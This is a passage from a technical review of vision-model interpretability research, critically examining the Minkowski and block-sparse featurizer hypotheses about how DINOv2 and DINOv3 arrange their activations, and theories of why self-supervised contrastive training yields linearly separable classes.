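Each step is correct for one attention layer and one image, but the hypothesis concerns all the activations at a layer. The proofs treat the value vectors as given, whereas a vision transformer computes them from each image's own tokens, so they differ between images. Suppose a head's value vectors are (0, 0) and (2, 0) for one image and (0, 0) and (0, 2) for another. Its outputs lie on a different segment for each image, and the point (1, 1), halfway between the far ends, is on neither. A fixed set of archetypes would require the value vectors of different images to fall in roughly the same places. That may happen, but attention does not guarantee it. Treating every value vector from every image as an archetype would produce a list too long to explain anything.

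The argument does not imply sparse tiles either. The Base model has 12 heads per layer, and each adds an output to every token. If each head is a tile, all 12 are active for every token.

A head's outputs may also lie in its region without filling it. Fel and colleagues prove that a head can reach every point in its region if its attention scores can take any combination of values. A head in the Base model computes the scores for 261 tokens from a query of only 64 numbers, so most combinations are impossible. The head might still fill its region without them, but the proof does not show that it does.

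Attention is also only one part of a layer, whose output includes the incoming token and the result of the feedforward step. The incoming token is less of a problem, since it is a sum of earlier outputs, including those of earlier heads. But the feedforward step is nonlinear and does not preserve weighted averages. For example, a function that sets negative numbers to zero sends −1 to 0 and 1 to 1. The average of these outputs is 0.5, but the average of the inputs is 0, which the function sends to 0. The feedforward step also ends by adding up fixed vectors, one per hidden unit, with coefficients that need not sum to one. This resembles the sum of directions in the linear hypothesis more than a weighted average of archetypes.

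Normalisation causes a further difficulty. Vision transformers repeatedly rescale each token by an amount that depends on the token. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a linear operation with a fixed offset, but add that many normalisation methods become one after training, when their statistics stay fixed. That is true of batch normalisation, but the layer normalisation in DINOv2 still computes new statistics for every token. It places tokens on a curved surface, like a stretched sphere, and the midpoint of two points on such a surface lies inside it rather than on it. Activations after this step can therefore match a Minkowski sum of flat-sided regions only approximately.

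### Three tests on DINOv2

The hypothesis has to be tested empirically because the architecture does not settle whether it is true. Fel and colleagues ran three tests on tokens from the last layer of DINOv2 Base, using ImageNet validation images.

The test of the Minkowski sum compared straight lines between tokens with paths that passed through a series of real tokens, each a near neighbour of the last. The straight lines quickly moved away from the real tokens, while the other paths stayed close to the data throughout. Fel and colleagues interpret a path through neighbouring tokens as a series of short moves along the faces of the regions.

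The straight-line result is a problem for the strict form of the hypothesis. If the activations fill a Minkowski sum of convex regions, the straight line between any two activations stays inside the sum. In the example, the midpoint of any two tokens in the four-sided region is another possible token. The result is compatible with the looser reading, because two tokens that use different tiles could have a midpoint that needs too many tiles. It would also be compatible with curved surfaces or separate clusters. The result for the other paths would be expected under any hypothesis, since their stops are real tokens and each step is short.

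The second test used archetypal analysis, a method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman introduced in 1994. If the rows of A are an image's tokens, the method looks for a small set of archetypes R such that

R = UA and A ≈ VR,

where every row of U and V has non-negative weights that sum to one. The archetypes are thus weighted averages of tokens, and the method rebuilds each token as a weighted average of archetypes. For tokens at (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), the first three can serve as archetypes, and the weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 rebuild the fourth. This corresponds to a hypothesis with only one active tile.

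With about 10 archetypes per image, archetypal analysis matched or beat an SAE at reconstructing the tokens. Fel and colleagues consider this striking because archetypal analysis is much more constrained. A random point in a high-dimensional space is also very unlikely to fall within the region spanned by a few others.

The comparison may have been unfair, however. Archetypal analysis chose new archetypes for every image, so 10 archetypes of 768 numbers each gave it 7,680 numbers fitted to that image. An SAE normally uses one dictionary for all images. Neither version of the paper, including the appendices, explains how the SAE baseline was trained or whether it was refitted to each image. If the baseline used the shared dictionary, the test mostly compares a description tailored to one image with a general one.

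A low error is also weak evidence of convexity. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, and principal component analysis finds the nine-dimensional fit with the lowest possible error. If archetypal analysis has a low error, the tokens must lie close to a nine-dimensional space, which the smooth colour maps had already suggested. To support convexity, an experiment would have to show that restricting the weights to averages adds almost no error to that best fit. The hypothesis also requires the same archetypes to recur across images, which fitting each image separately cannot test.

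For the third test, Fel and colleagues calculated how strongly pairs of archetypes were active together. After they reordered the table of results by clustering, bright blocks appeared along its diagonal, which they take as a sign of tiles. Clustering places similar rows next to each other, so some blocks could appear by chance, and they report no shuffled version for comparison. They did make such comparisons for the SAE's codes and found little evidence of separate groups, so whether blocks appear may depend on the method used to extract the concepts.

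Tiles also may not produce blocks. Suppose rabbits and foxes appear on the left and right equally often, and every token sits exactly at one animal archetype and one position archetype. "Rabbit" and "fox" are never active together, although they belong to the same tile, while "rabbit" and "left" are active together in a quarter of tokens. The blocks would match the tiles only if each tile switched on and off as a unit and tokens usually mixed several archetypes from the same tile.

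Fel and colleagues describe their results as "compatible evidence, not proof" and note that several other geometries could produce the same patterns. Their proposal is a working hypothesis based on observations of a single model, and they do not claim that it contradicts the linear hypothesis. They also propose more specific tests, such as checking whether the codes form blocks that correspond to individual attention heads. Recording each head's output separately would make this test possible and also show whether the head's value vectors fall in the same places across images.

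### A prediction about steering

The two hypotheses also have different implications for steering, which means changing an activation while the model runs to strengthen a concept. Under the linear hypothesis, researchers usually add a multiple of the concept's direction, and the geometry doesn't limit how large that multiple can be. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, the effect should grow until the activation reaches the archetype and then level off. Going further would produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes.

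In the example, moving the animal part from (3.25, 1) to the rabbit archetype at (4, 1) moves the token from (3.75, 1) to (4.5, 1), where it is as rabbit-like as it can be. Moving the token further in the same direction keeps it inside the permitted region until (5, 1), but the extra movement looks like a change of position, as if the rabbit were further to the right. No combination of archetypes produces a token beyond (5, 1).

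Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with SAE atoms often stops helping, or starts to do harm, when the added vector is too large. They illustrate the prediction with a diagram but do not test it on DINOv2. A levelling off in the effect of steering would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because normalisation has a similar effect under any hypothesis. As the added vector grows, it dominates the token, and the rescaled result approaches a fixed point. The location of the limit would be more distinctive evidence, since if archetypes are real, steering from different tokens should stop working near the same archetype, at a distance that depends on where each token started.

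## Concepts as subspaces with several dimensions

Many visual properties vary continuously. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) gives the example of a tree, which can be tall or short, green or bare, a birch or a willow. A single direction can record how strongly "tree" is present, but not which of these trees the image shows. The convex regions of the Minkowski hypothesis allow for this variation, but describe it as a mixture of extreme examples.

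In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) propose modelling a concept as a small subspace, which has no corners and contains all linear combinations of a few directions. Their block-sparse featurizer (BSF) divides its atoms into equal-sized blocks, and the atoms in a block switch on or off together.

### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

A manifold is a smooth shape, such as a curve or a surface. BSFs rest on the assumption that an activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional manifolds:

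x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s,

where each m is a point on a different manifold and s is much smaller than the total number of manifolds. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis.

Suppose a network represents the angle θ of a curved line as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. One number determines the point, but the circle needs two dimensions. The coordinates are (1, 0) at 0° and (0.71, 0.71) at 45°. An ordinary sparsity limit counts the second point as twice as costly as the first, although each represents one curve at one angle. A limit that fits the model would restrict how many manifolds are present and leave the position on each one free. BSFs therefore count active blocks instead of active coordinates. The code z should minimise

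½‖x − zD‖² + λN(z),

where D is the dictionary and N(z) is the number of blocks with a non-zero coordinate.

Fel and colleagues prove that this gives the most probable code under three assumptions: the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², each block is active independently with probability p, and the coordinates of an active block are uniformly distributed in a ball of volume V. The penalty per active block is then λ = σ² log[(1 − p)V/p], which is larger for rarer blocks. Because V depends on the units of measurement, the proof supports penalising the number of active blocks but does not settle how large the penalty should be. It also assumes the dictionary is known. The objective does not favour curves, because the assumed coordinates fill a ball, so researchers have to inspect the codes to find out what shape lies within each subspace a BSF finds.

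The length of a block's code indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the code's position indicates which version. Rotating a block's atoms and coordinates together changes neither the length nor the reconstruction, so the individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. To display a block, Fel and colleagues run principal component analysis on its contributions and colour each image patch by the first three components.

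### Three variants, none with a ReLU

Finding the exact minimum would take far too long for a large dictionary, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations:

- The Vanilla BSF learns its encoder and decoder separately and keeps the k blocks with the longest codes.
- The Grassmannian BSF selects blocks in the same way, but the atoms within a block must have length one and be at right angles to each other. The encoder is the transposed decoder, multiplied by one learned number.
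- The Group Lasso BSF subtracts a learned threshold from the length of each block's code and sets the code to zero if it is shorter than the threshold. With a threshold of 1, the code (3, 4) has its length reduced from 5 to 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), while (0.6, 0.6) becomes (0, 0).

With one atom per block, the Vanilla BSF is a TopK SAE whose coefficients can be negative. Fel and colleagues use this as their SAE baseline.

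A ReLU would interfere with all three variants because it sets negative coordinates to zero. A block with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) could then represent only the quarter of the circle where both coordinates are positive, and the point (−1, 0) would become (0, 0). A block with three perpendicular atoms could represent only an eighth of its subspace. An SAE with a ReLU needs additional atoms to represent the missing parts, which may explain the pairs of opposite atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary.

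### A test on data with known answers

To test whether BSFs can separate manifolds, Fel and colleagues created artificial activations with 128 dimensions. They defined 128 factors, half line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each factor had its own randomly oriented subspace, and every activation was the sum of points from four factors. For each factor, they picked the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence and measured how well that block alone reconstructed the factor's contribution. The average R² was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three BSFs and about 0.53 for a TopK SAE. An oracle given the true subspaces reached 0.99.

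However, the data satisfy every assumption of the model. The factors add together, occur independently and lie in low-dimensional subspaces, and there is no noise. Each method also used the best settings from a search, and the best Vanilla BSF kept exactly four blocks, the true number of active factors. The test shows that BSFs work if activations have this structure, but not that DINOv3's activations have it.

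Some of the SAE's disadvantage also comes from the scoring. For each factor, Fel and colleagues counted only as many SAE atoms as the factor has dimensions, which is at most three. An SAE that covers a circle with 20 atoms may preserve the whole circle, but it scores poorly because only two of those atoms count.

Changes to two other multidimensional methods provide some further evidence. SMixAE's score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues removed its rectifier, a softened form of ReLU, and replaced its selection rule. Because they made both changes together, the gain from removing the rectifier alone is unknown. MFA assigns each activation to one region instead of adding several contributions, and its score rose from 0.38 to 0.88 when they added its subspaces together.

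Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, repeated the test on similar data and obtained an average of 0.77 for a Grassmannian BSF. Some factors split between two blocks, each covering directions the other missed, even when there were exactly as many blocks as factors. When they let eight blocks be active instead of four, every factor split. Nobody knows the right number of active blocks for a real vision model, so this sensitivity matters more in practice than the near-perfect scores.

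The random seed partly determined which factors split, and each factor was captured by a single block in at least one of ten runs. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by preventing overlapping blocks from being active together, which raised the share of well-recovered factors from 77% to 90%.

### How accurate a reconstruction needs to be

Real activations have no true factors to compare with, and R² cannot be used to choose the best block size because it keeps rising as blocks get larger. Fel and colleagues therefore first measured how accurately activations must be preserved for different tasks. They rounded DINOv3's patch activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear probes trained on the original activations. Classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy.

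These levels may be too optimistic for a dictionary. Rounding errors are spread over all 768 coordinates, and many cancel out when a probe adds its weighted inputs, but a dictionary's errors can be systematic. If a dictionary has no atom for a certain texture, it removes that texture from every image, and a probe that relies on the texture could fail even at an R² of 0.95. An error in a direction to which a probe gives no weight does not affect its output.

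*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) studies a robot-control model. One version of the paper's BSF gave more weight to errors that would change the robot's actions, which lowered R² but preserved the model's predictions better.

Fel and colleagues also trained new probes directly on the codes. These did better than probes on the original activations for classification, and almost as well for segmentation and depth. This is more direct evidence that the codes retain the information needed for these tasks, although a new probe can adapt to errors that would make an existing one less accurate.

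### Description length

The minimum description length principle favours the explanation that compresses the data most. Fel and colleagues apply it by asking how many bits it would take to transmit an activation with a permitted error. The total has four parts:

L = log₂ C(G, k) + L(code) + L(residual) + L(dictionary)/N.

The first term is the code length needed to specify which k of the G blocks are active, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The next two terms are the code lengths for the coordinates and the reconstruction error. The dictionary is sent only once, so its code length is divided by the number of tokens N.

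Grouping atoms into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to specify which atoms are active. Specifying 4 of 1,000 blocks takes about 35 bits. If each block has three atoms, an SAE of the same size would have 3,000 atoms, and specifying 12 of them takes about 110 bits. Both codes must also transmit 12 coordinates. The SAE uses about 75 more bits because it can combine any 12 atoms, which is worthwhile only if the activations require that freedom. A block saves bits if its atoms are usually active together, but wastes coordinates if the concept requires only one atom.

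With a permitted error of 20%, the Grassmannian BSF on DINOv3 gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. These descriptions were shorter than the SAE's for every dictionary width and sparsity tested, and the best block size fell as the dictionary became wider. For the Vanilla BSF, which is an SAE when the block size is one, the best size was between one and three. Fel and colleagues describe the minima in description length as shallow and consider the direction of the effect more reliable than any particular block size.

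Their curves keep the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed as the block size changes, so a BSF with three-dimensional blocks has three times as many atoms and active coordinates as the SAE on the same curve. Naming the active blocks then takes the same amount of information in both, and any gain must come from a smaller residual, so the curves do not isolate the saving in the example above. Comparing dictionaries with equal numbers of atoms and active coordinates would be fairer.

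The calculation also treats the points inside a block as a Gaussian cloud. A direction whose variance is 15 times the permitted error takes ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits to encode, whether the points fill the cloud or follow a thin curve. The result therefore supports grouping atoms into subspaces, but gives little evidence about whether the subspaces contain manifolds.

### How many dimensions a concept has

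A block may not use all its dimensions. To measure how many it uses, Fel and colleagues calculated the stable rank of its codes, which is their total variance divided by the variance along the direction where they vary most. If the variances are 4, 2 and 2, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. In DINOv3, the average stable rank stayed near 3 even when blocks had 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions, perhaps because images show a three-dimensional world.

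That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Suppose one direction in a 16-dimensional block has a variance of 5 and the other fifteen have 0.67 each. The stable rank is 3, although the block uses all 16 dimensions. The effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread, is about 11.5. In the appendix, Fel and colleagues report that for blocks of this size, the effective rank is about 10 for the Vanilla and Grassmannian BSFs (roughly 60–66% of the available dimensions) and below 3 for the Group Lasso BSF.

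The number also varies between models. In the robot-control model, the average stable rank of 16-dimensional blocks was about 5.3. A block doesn't always contain exactly one concept. In experiments on artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that had merged up to three separate line segments. A block that merged three would look like a three-dimensional concept even though it contained three one-dimensional ones.

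### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an older image classifier with a well-studied group of neurons that detect curved lines. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of angles, and earlier research with SAEs found atoms for many of the angles the neurons missed. Fel and colleagues found a single BSF block active at every angle, which suggests the separate detectors are parts of one circular structure.

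They rotated an artificial curve through 360° and recorded the block's contribution m(θ) at each angle. They then split m(θ) into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

| Mode | Share of variance (%) | Rotation after which it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 360° |
| 2 | 18 | 180° |
| 3 | 12 | 120° |

The second mode could explain why some curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180°.

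Fourier modes can describe any periodic response, including noise, so Fel and colleagues ran a control. They kept only the first mode of the block's input and replaced the rest with random noise. The second and third modes then each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance. This rules out noise as the source of the higher modes, but it does not show that the network represents each symmetry separately, since a ring of narrowly tuned detectors would also produce several modes of declining strength. The first four modes of the network's raw response account for 44%, 26%, 17% and 7% of the variance, which fits this simpler explanation.

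The example also shows why assigning a dimension to a concept is hard. The manifold is one-dimensional because only the angle varies, but each mode needs two directions, so the first three modes occupy six. If the modes are orthogonal to each other and each splits its variance evenly between its two directions, the stable rank is about 3.4.

### Lighting and shadow in DINOv3

For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues mostly used three-dimensional Grassmannian blocks. Some blocks track position within an object. The codes of one block change smoothly from the base of an arch to its top, and another block tracks position along a hand from wrist to fingertips. Maps of active blocks were also smoother across the image than maps of single SAE atoms, about five times as smooth for four-dimensional blocks with 64 blocks active. Blocks that follow whole surfaces would produce smooth maps, but so would blocks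 that merge several neighbouring parts.

Single blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single atoms did. The comparison gives blocks an advantage, because Fel and colleagues chose the best direction within each block for every class, while an atom has only one direction.

The lighting experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the property they were looking for, a kind of test that the shadow concepts in DINOv2 lacked. They rendered 12 three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving a virtual sun around and above them. They searched for blocks whose contributions changed with the lighting across all 12 models. One block tracked how much sunlight reached the object, and another tracked the amount of cast shadow. The length of the first block's code followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, and both blocks were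 active for every model.

Fel and colleagues chose these two blocks because they matched the lighting best, so it would be useful to test them on objects not used in the search. The main result also concerns the length of the code, which is a single number, so an ordinary SAE atom could track brightness in the same way. The only evidence that the concept needs several dimensions is that positions inside the block order the patches by how brightly lit they are.

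### Steering image generation

If a block contains the possible variations of a concept, moving through it should produce those variations in the output. Fel and colleagues tested this in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They prompted it for a pretzel, found the block associated with pretzels, and set the block's contribution to values that had occurred for real images. Different values produced pretzels with different twists and braids.

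They also fitted a flexible grid, called a Kohonen map, to the cloud of points in a block. Neighbouring grid positions correspond to neighbouring parts of the cloud, and moving across the grid gradually changed features such as the brim of a hat or the milk pattern in a cup of coffee. The grid's two axes had no clear meaning. Staying close to real activations avoids pushing an activation too far in one direction, but Fel and colleagues show this only with example images. They do not measure image quality or compare the results with SAE steering.

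The study of the robot-control model does include such a comparison. The task was to make a robot arm reach for an object other than the one named in the instruction, while changing as few features as possible. The table shows the effect on new scenes as a percentage of the effect of replacing the whole activation.

| Information changed | Blocks needed | SAE atoms needed | Effect with blocks (%) | Effect with atoms (%) |
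|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 2.2 | 3.5 | 83.8 | 81.9 |
| Image | 20.4 | 36.3 | 84.6 | 97.3 |
| Target position | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99.7 | 98.2 |

The BSF needed fewer features than the SAE in two of the three cases, but each of its blocks has three coordinates, and it needed more coordinates than the SAE in all three cases. The SAE also had a clearly larger effect when the change concerned the image. Blocks may still be easier for people to work with, but these results do not show that they give better control overall.

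### Regrouping the atoms of a sparse autoencoder

SAEs may preserve manifolds even if no single atom represents one. Eight atoms spaced evenly around a circle can approximate every point on it with one active atom at a time. The error is largest halfway between two atoms, where it is about 15% of the point's squared length with eight atoms and about 4% with 16. Covering a manifold with local atoms is called tiling. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs that slightly reduced their training loss by tiling a circle with more atoms, which could leave fewer atoms for rare concepts.

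Bhalla and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can capture a concept manifold. In compact capture, the same small group of atoms represents every point on the manifold. In shattering, almost separate sets of atoms represent different parts of it. Dilution lies between them, with many partly overlapping atoms. They examined five SAE designs on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found mainly dilution. When the concept was the calendar year, for example, some atoms responded to the final digit and others to the decade.

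They then tried to recover the manifolds by grouping atoms according to when they are active. If sᵢ is 1 when atom i is active and −1 when it is not, their model gives a pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often an atom is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two atoms tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Either sign can indicate a shared manifold. For instance, atoms for cold and hot weather belong to one temperature scale but are rarely active together. Grouping atoms by strong couplings of either sign recovered manifolds for temperature and colour, and an unexpected one for scientific uncertainty. Grouping them by cosine similarity did not work, because atoms for different parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions.

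This interpretation would explain some of the instability between SAE runs. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, individual atoms matched poorly, but the codes for points on one manifold agreed well.

Regrouping is less reliable when concepts tend to occur together, since atoms from different manifolds are then also active together. Jerpelea and Ananthram measured this on their artificial data:

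| Method | R², independent factors | R², correlated factors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms regrouped (better of two methods) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping therefore recovered much, but not all, of the difference. The other regrouping method fell from 0.60 to 0.41 when the factors were correlated. Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried to regroup atoms from SAEs on real vision models and had little success. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind both their study and the BSF, says that regrouping is probably not the most efficient approach.

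### Blocks can still divide or mix concepts

A BSF can hold a whole concept in one block, but its training rewards only accurate reconstruction. On DINOv3 and CLIP, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features were split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature.

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, measured how consistent the blocks are on DINOv3. They trained BSFs with 75 blocks, selected the image regions where each block responded most strongly, and asked AI reviewers whether pairs of regions shared a specific meaning, such as an object, part or material. The reviewers, who did not know which method had produced the pairs, found a shared meaning in 59.9% of pairs for the Vanilla BSF. Some mixing is unavoidable with so few blocks, so a larger dictionary might score higher.

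A second measure used dictionaries with 4,096 blocks. For each type of object, it compared the average activation on the object with the average on its surroundings, and calculated how much of the difference one block could reconstruct. The Vanilla BSF scored 21%, so most of the difference lay outside the chosen block.

Chang and Krutsylo improved both results by using outlines of labelled objects during training. The share of pairs with a common meaning rose to 93.4%, and the reconstructed difference rose to 43%. In the larger dictionaries, the overall R² fell from 0.80 to 0.77. The improvement extended partly to object types whose labels they had withheld. But this guidance shapes the blocks around categories people chose, so the blocks are weaker evidence of how the model itself organises concepts.

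Fel and colleagues present the sum of manifolds as a hypothesis about vision models. They expect blocks to be a poor match for language and video, where concepts may be hierarchical or unfold over time. Even in images, concepts probably differ in how many dimensions they need, but a BSF gives every block the same number. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried to train dictionaries with blocks of one, two and three dimensions, using four selection rules, but none assigned the factors to blocks of the right size. A correct assignment would have given a lower error, but training could not reach it because, once a factor had settled in a block of the wrong size, moving it would first have raised the error for a long time.

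## Why training without labels yields classes that a linear probe can separate

Directions, convex regions and blocks describe how a trained model arranges its activations, but they don't explain why a flat boundary can separate photographs of rabbits from other photographs when training never used the label "rabbit". Most proposed explanations start from augmentations, the random crops, blurs and colour changes that turn one photograph into many views. The best-developed ones concern contrastive learning, a relative of DINOv2's method that trains a network to give similar vectors to two views of one image and dissimilar vectors to views of different images.

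### Alignment and uniformity

Contrastive methods usually scale each vector to length one, so all the vectors lie on a sphere. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, measured two properties of the resulting arrangement. If f(x) is the vector for view x, the alignment loss is the average of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖² over pairs of views of the same image. The uniformity loss is

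log E[exp(−t‖f(x) − f(y)‖²)],

where E is the average over random pairs and t is a positive constant. It is lowest when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere.

Wang and Isola proved that the contrastive loss splits into two terms as the number of comparison images grows. Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and a perfectly even spread, where one is possible, minimises the second. A finite dataset cannot have both, because perfect alignment reduces each image to a single point. Training directly on measures of alignment and even spread worked at least as well as the contrastive loss. DINOv2's objective has rough counterparts to both, since it matches crops of one image and penalises images that lie too close together.

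If a class gathers in one small cap of the sphere, a flat boundary can separate it from the rest. Alignment and uniformity don't make a class gather, so something else must bring different images of the same class together. Suppose all views of an image map to the same point, with two cat images at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and two dog images at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Alignment is perfect and the four points are evenly spaced, yet no straight line separates cats from dogs. Swapping one cat with one dog makes the classes separable but leaves the alignment and uniformity losses unchanged.

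### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, proposed that classes become linearly separable because views of different images overlap. For example, a close crop of one cat's fur can look almost the same as a crop of another's. Their augmentation graph has a node for every view of every image that could occur, including images outside the training set. The weight of the link between two views is the probability that a randomly chosen image produces both. Images of two very different French bulldogs may have no view in common, but a chain of images of intermediate bulldogs can connect them.

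Dividing each weight by the square root of the product of the two nodes' total weights gives a matrix Ā. An eigenvector of Ā is a vector that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues give similar values to strongly linked nodes, which is why spectral clustering, an older method, uses them to find groups in a graph. HaoChen and colleagues designed a loss that recovers them:

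L(f) = −2 E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x⁻))²].

Here x and x⁺ are views of one image, and x⁻ is a view of an independently chosen image. Apart from a constant, this loss equals the squared error of approximating Ā by FFᵀ, where each row of F is the rescaled vector of one view. The best F with k columns uses the k leading eigenvectors of Ā. The network may mix these eigenvectors linearly or rescale individual views, but neither changes how well a linear probe can do.

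In a small example, the four nodes are two cats and two dogs. Each node has weight 1 with itself and with the other animal of its class, and 0.1 with each animal of the other class. Every row of the table of weights sums to 2.2, so Ā is that table divided by 2.2.

| Eigenvector (cat, cat, dog, dog) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.82 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0 |

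The second eigenvector separates the classes. If a network with two output dimensions minimises the loss, it gives both cats the vector (1, 0.90) and both dogs (1, −0.90), up to a rotation. A probe can then tell cats from dogs by the sign of the second coordinate alone.

The graph contains no labels, so this works only if its clusters match the classes. Suppose instead that one cat and one dog are on grass and the others are on a sofa, and that the weight is 1 between animals in the same place and 0.1 otherwise. The second eigenvector separates grass from sofa. The cat and the dog on grass receive identical vectors, so no probe can separate them.

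HaoChen and colleagues' main theorem states when a linear probe will succeed:

probe error ≤ C · α/ρ²,

where C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The quantity α is the error of the best possible classifier that sees a single view, and it is small when few links cross between classes. The quantity ρ measures how well connected each cluster is. It depends on conductance, the share of a group's total link weight that leaves the group. In the first example, this is 9% for the two cats together and 55% for one cat alone. If the graph has m clusters, dividing it into m + 1 groups must break at least one of them, and ρ is the smallest value that the highest conductance among those groups can then have. The bound also requires more than 2m output dimensions, and at least twice as many dimensions as classes.

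Ignoring C, an α of 0.001 and a ρ of 0.1 limit the error to 10%. Raising α to 0.01 raises the limit to 100%, which guarantees nothing. Nobody can calculate α and ρ for the graph of all possible photographs, so the theorem gives sufficient conditions for a low error but doesn't predict a model's accuracy. It also helps explain why one frozen model can serve many classification tasks, because a class may consist of several clusters, such as dog breeds, and any grouping of the clusters into classes satisfies the same condition.

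### The role of the architecture

The theorem depends on the images, the augmentations and the loss, and its only assumption about the network is that it is flexible enough to reach the minimum. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022), Saunshi, Ash and colleagues argued that the explanation must also include inductive biases, which are tendencies of an architecture or training algorithm to find some solutions rather than others.

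The first example uses inputs that are lists of +1s and −1s, with a label that depends only on the first few entries. The augmentation multiplies the remaining entries by a random number between 0 and 1. This changes only entries that don't affect the label, but it preserves every sign, so each augmented view can come from only one input.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy (%) |
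|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand, good | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed by hand, spurious | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The first two rows have the same loss, but one has perfect accuracy and the other is no better than guessing. The linear network has the worst loss in the table but almost perfect accuracy, because it is too simple to represent the spurious solution.

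When views of different inputs do not overlap, each input is an isolated cluster in the augmentation graph. If we remove all links between different animals in the earlier example, (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes as good an eigenvector as (1, 1, −1, −1). Saunshi and colleagues prove that if there are also many more inputs than dimensions, every representation has a counterpart with equal or lower loss but near-chance accuracy. A guarantee that ignores the architecture therefore cannot rule out near-chance accuracy in this case.

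The same problem appeared in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each photograph was given a few pseudorandom pixels that identified it and survived augmentation. A ResNet-18, a convolutional network, still learned useful features without relying on the pixels. A vision transformer reached a much lower loss, but a probe on its features did little better than chance. With the full set of standard augmentations and no added pixels, the two architectures behaved alike. DINOv2 has the same basic design as the vision transformer, so it may depend more on its augmentations and training data than a convolutional network would.

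To test whether ordinary views overlap, Saunshi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 photographs from one class had produced a given view. It was right more than 99.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence against the graph theory than it may seem, because HaoChen and colleagues had already noted that images in a finite dataset almost never share a view, and the chains in their theory run through images that nobody photographed. But a network can benefit from these chains only if it generalises sensibly to unseen images, which depends on its architecture.

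Theorists have since mostly accepted the objection and tried to include the architecture in their analyses. Saunshi and colleagues derived a bound for networks that are linear in a fixed set of features, and it explains the linear network's success in the table. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that a network of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. Their result also relaxes the earlier requirement for more dimensions than clusters, which would be hard to meet if every breed, pose and background formed its own cluster.

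Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They assume that a few hidden factors generate each image and ask when contrastive learning recovers the distances between them. Under idealised assumptions it does so, up to a rotation, if the views of an image can vary every factor. Common augmentations leave many factors fixed. For example, no crop, flip or colour change turns a sitting cat into a standing one. When some factors always stay fixed, a distorted arrangement can have a strictly lower loss than the correct one. Correcting the loss makes the correct arrangement optimal again, but distorted ones can have the same loss, so which one the model learns still depends on the architecture.

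### How far the theory reaches DINOv2

DINOv2 trains a student to copy a changing teacher instead of using this contrastive loss, so its training need not minimise any fixed quantity. Dai, Li and Schuurmans (2026), in *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning*, nevertheless place DINO in the same family as contrastive methods. They classify it as a form of power iteration, a standard way to find a leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by a matrix.

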